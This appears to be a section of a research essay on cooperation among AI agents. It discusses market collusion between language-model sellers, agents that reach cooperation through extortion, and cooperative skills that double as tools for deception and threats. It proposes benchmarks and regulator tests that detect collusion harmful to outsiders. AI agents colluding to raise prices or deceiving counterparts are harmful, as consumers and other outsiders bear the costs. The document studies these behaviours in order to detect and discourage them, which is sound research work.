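Firms that buy the same model may find it especially easy to collude. Hammond and colleagues suggest that systems derived from the same underlying model may be better at reasoning about each other. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) studies collusion in markets where the sellers use different language models. Like cross-play in Hanabi, such tests show whether agents can coordinate with unfamiliar partners, but here successful coordination is undesirable.

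### Skills that serve both purposes

Training agents to cooperate may also make them better at harming people, as Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge. An agent that understands what others want can use this to find better agreements or to find the others' weaknesses. Learning to send messages that others believe helps it gain their trust, but also helps it deceive them. An agent that can commit itself convincingly can make threats as well as promises.

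Earlier experiments with the prisoner's dilemma support this. The Southampton programs cooperated with their teammates to the disadvantage of everyone else, and Meulemans and colleagues' agents reached mutual cooperation through extortion.

Helpful skills can't always be separated from harmful ones. Contracts help people cooperate because a court can punish anyone who breaks them. Dafoe and colleagues conclude that cooperation often depends partly on some ability to coerce.

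They still expect large improvements in cooperative skill to do more good than harm if many people share them. Cooperation by definition benefits those who take part, while harm to outsiders is a side effect and, they think, often a smaller one. They also argue that improvements in coercion tend to cancel out when everyone gets them, much as two evenly matched chess players stay evenly matched if both take lessons. Finally, they point to history, in which larger and more inclusive groups, from multicellular organisms to modern states, have tended to do better than smaller parasitic ones.

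These arguments depend heavily on who gets the new skills. In the petrol example, the drivers lose at least as much as the stations gain. Drivers could protect themselves if they had their own agents to compare prices and switch to the cheapest station, but the stations can benefit from better software before the drivers have any. Giving everyone capable agents can cause problems too. Hammond and colleagues warn that if AI assistants moved their users' savings at the first sign of a better offer, banks could face sudden mass withdrawals.

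The argument that coercion cancels out works best for skills that only move wealth around. For destructive skills, Dafoe and colleagues rely on deterrence and give nuclear weapons as an example. But deterrence can fail, and one failure could outweigh many years of success. The historical argument is suggestive at best, because large groups also formed through conquest, and the surviving groups are not a representative sample of those that people tried to build.

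A more practical reply is to concentrate on skills that favour cooperation over coercion. Dafoe and colleagues suggest cheap talk, because an agent can ignore messages that don't help it. They also suggest contracts that bind everyone who signs, because these may be harder to use as threats than one-sided commitments. But both protect only the people taking part. If two petrol stations agree to keep prices high, drivers can't ignore the messages because they never hear them, and the contract binds only the stations, which profit from it. The contracts and mediators that raised cooperation among language models in CoopEval could work just as well for a cartel.

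### What a benchmark should reward

Most benchmarks of cooperation reward the players' joint payoff. That is reasonable in Hanabi, where nobody outside the team has anything at stake, and for agents that share a company's computing budget, as long as their work is harmless. But when the players are competitors in a market, this rewards them for colluding at other people's expense.

Researchers could add outsiders' welfare to the score, but they would then have to decide how much weight to give it. If drivers buy the same amount of petrol at either price, higher prices only move money from drivers to stations, and the total stays the same. Low prices score better only if high ones discourage some purchases, or if the researchers count a driver's euro for more than a station's. They would also have to decide whose interests to include. Many people would side with the prosecutor if the prisoners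 were bank robbers, but with the prisoners if their only crime were criticising the government, although the payoff table could be the same in both cases.

A benchmark could instead test whether an agent refuses to cooperate only when cooperation would harm outsiders. Researchers might give agents the same payoffs in two situations. In one, two companies can each contribute to repairing a road that the whole town uses. In the other, they can each keep their prices high. An agent that maximizes only the joint payoff will cooperate in both, while one that also considers outsiders should cooperate only on the road. The score has to include both situations, because an agent that always refuses would otherwise appear to consider outsiders. Language models' choices depend on the story as well as the payoffs, so researchers would need many versions of each situation, including some in which the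 harm to outsiders isn't obvious.

On an ordinary prisoner's dilemma benchmark, an agent that refused to fix prices would count as a defector. Yadav and colleagues' method of automating part of an exchange could show whether an agent refuses a harmful deal on purpose or is just bad at reaching agreements.

This kind of test makes sense only for agents that have information about outsiders. Calvano and colleagues' algorithms learned from their own profits, so they could not take customers' losses into account. For such algorithms, a regulator could simulate the whole market, compare prices with the competitive level, then make one seller cut its price and watch the others. If the other sellers also cut their prices and all of them later return to the old high price, the algorithms are probably colluding, whatever their designers intended.
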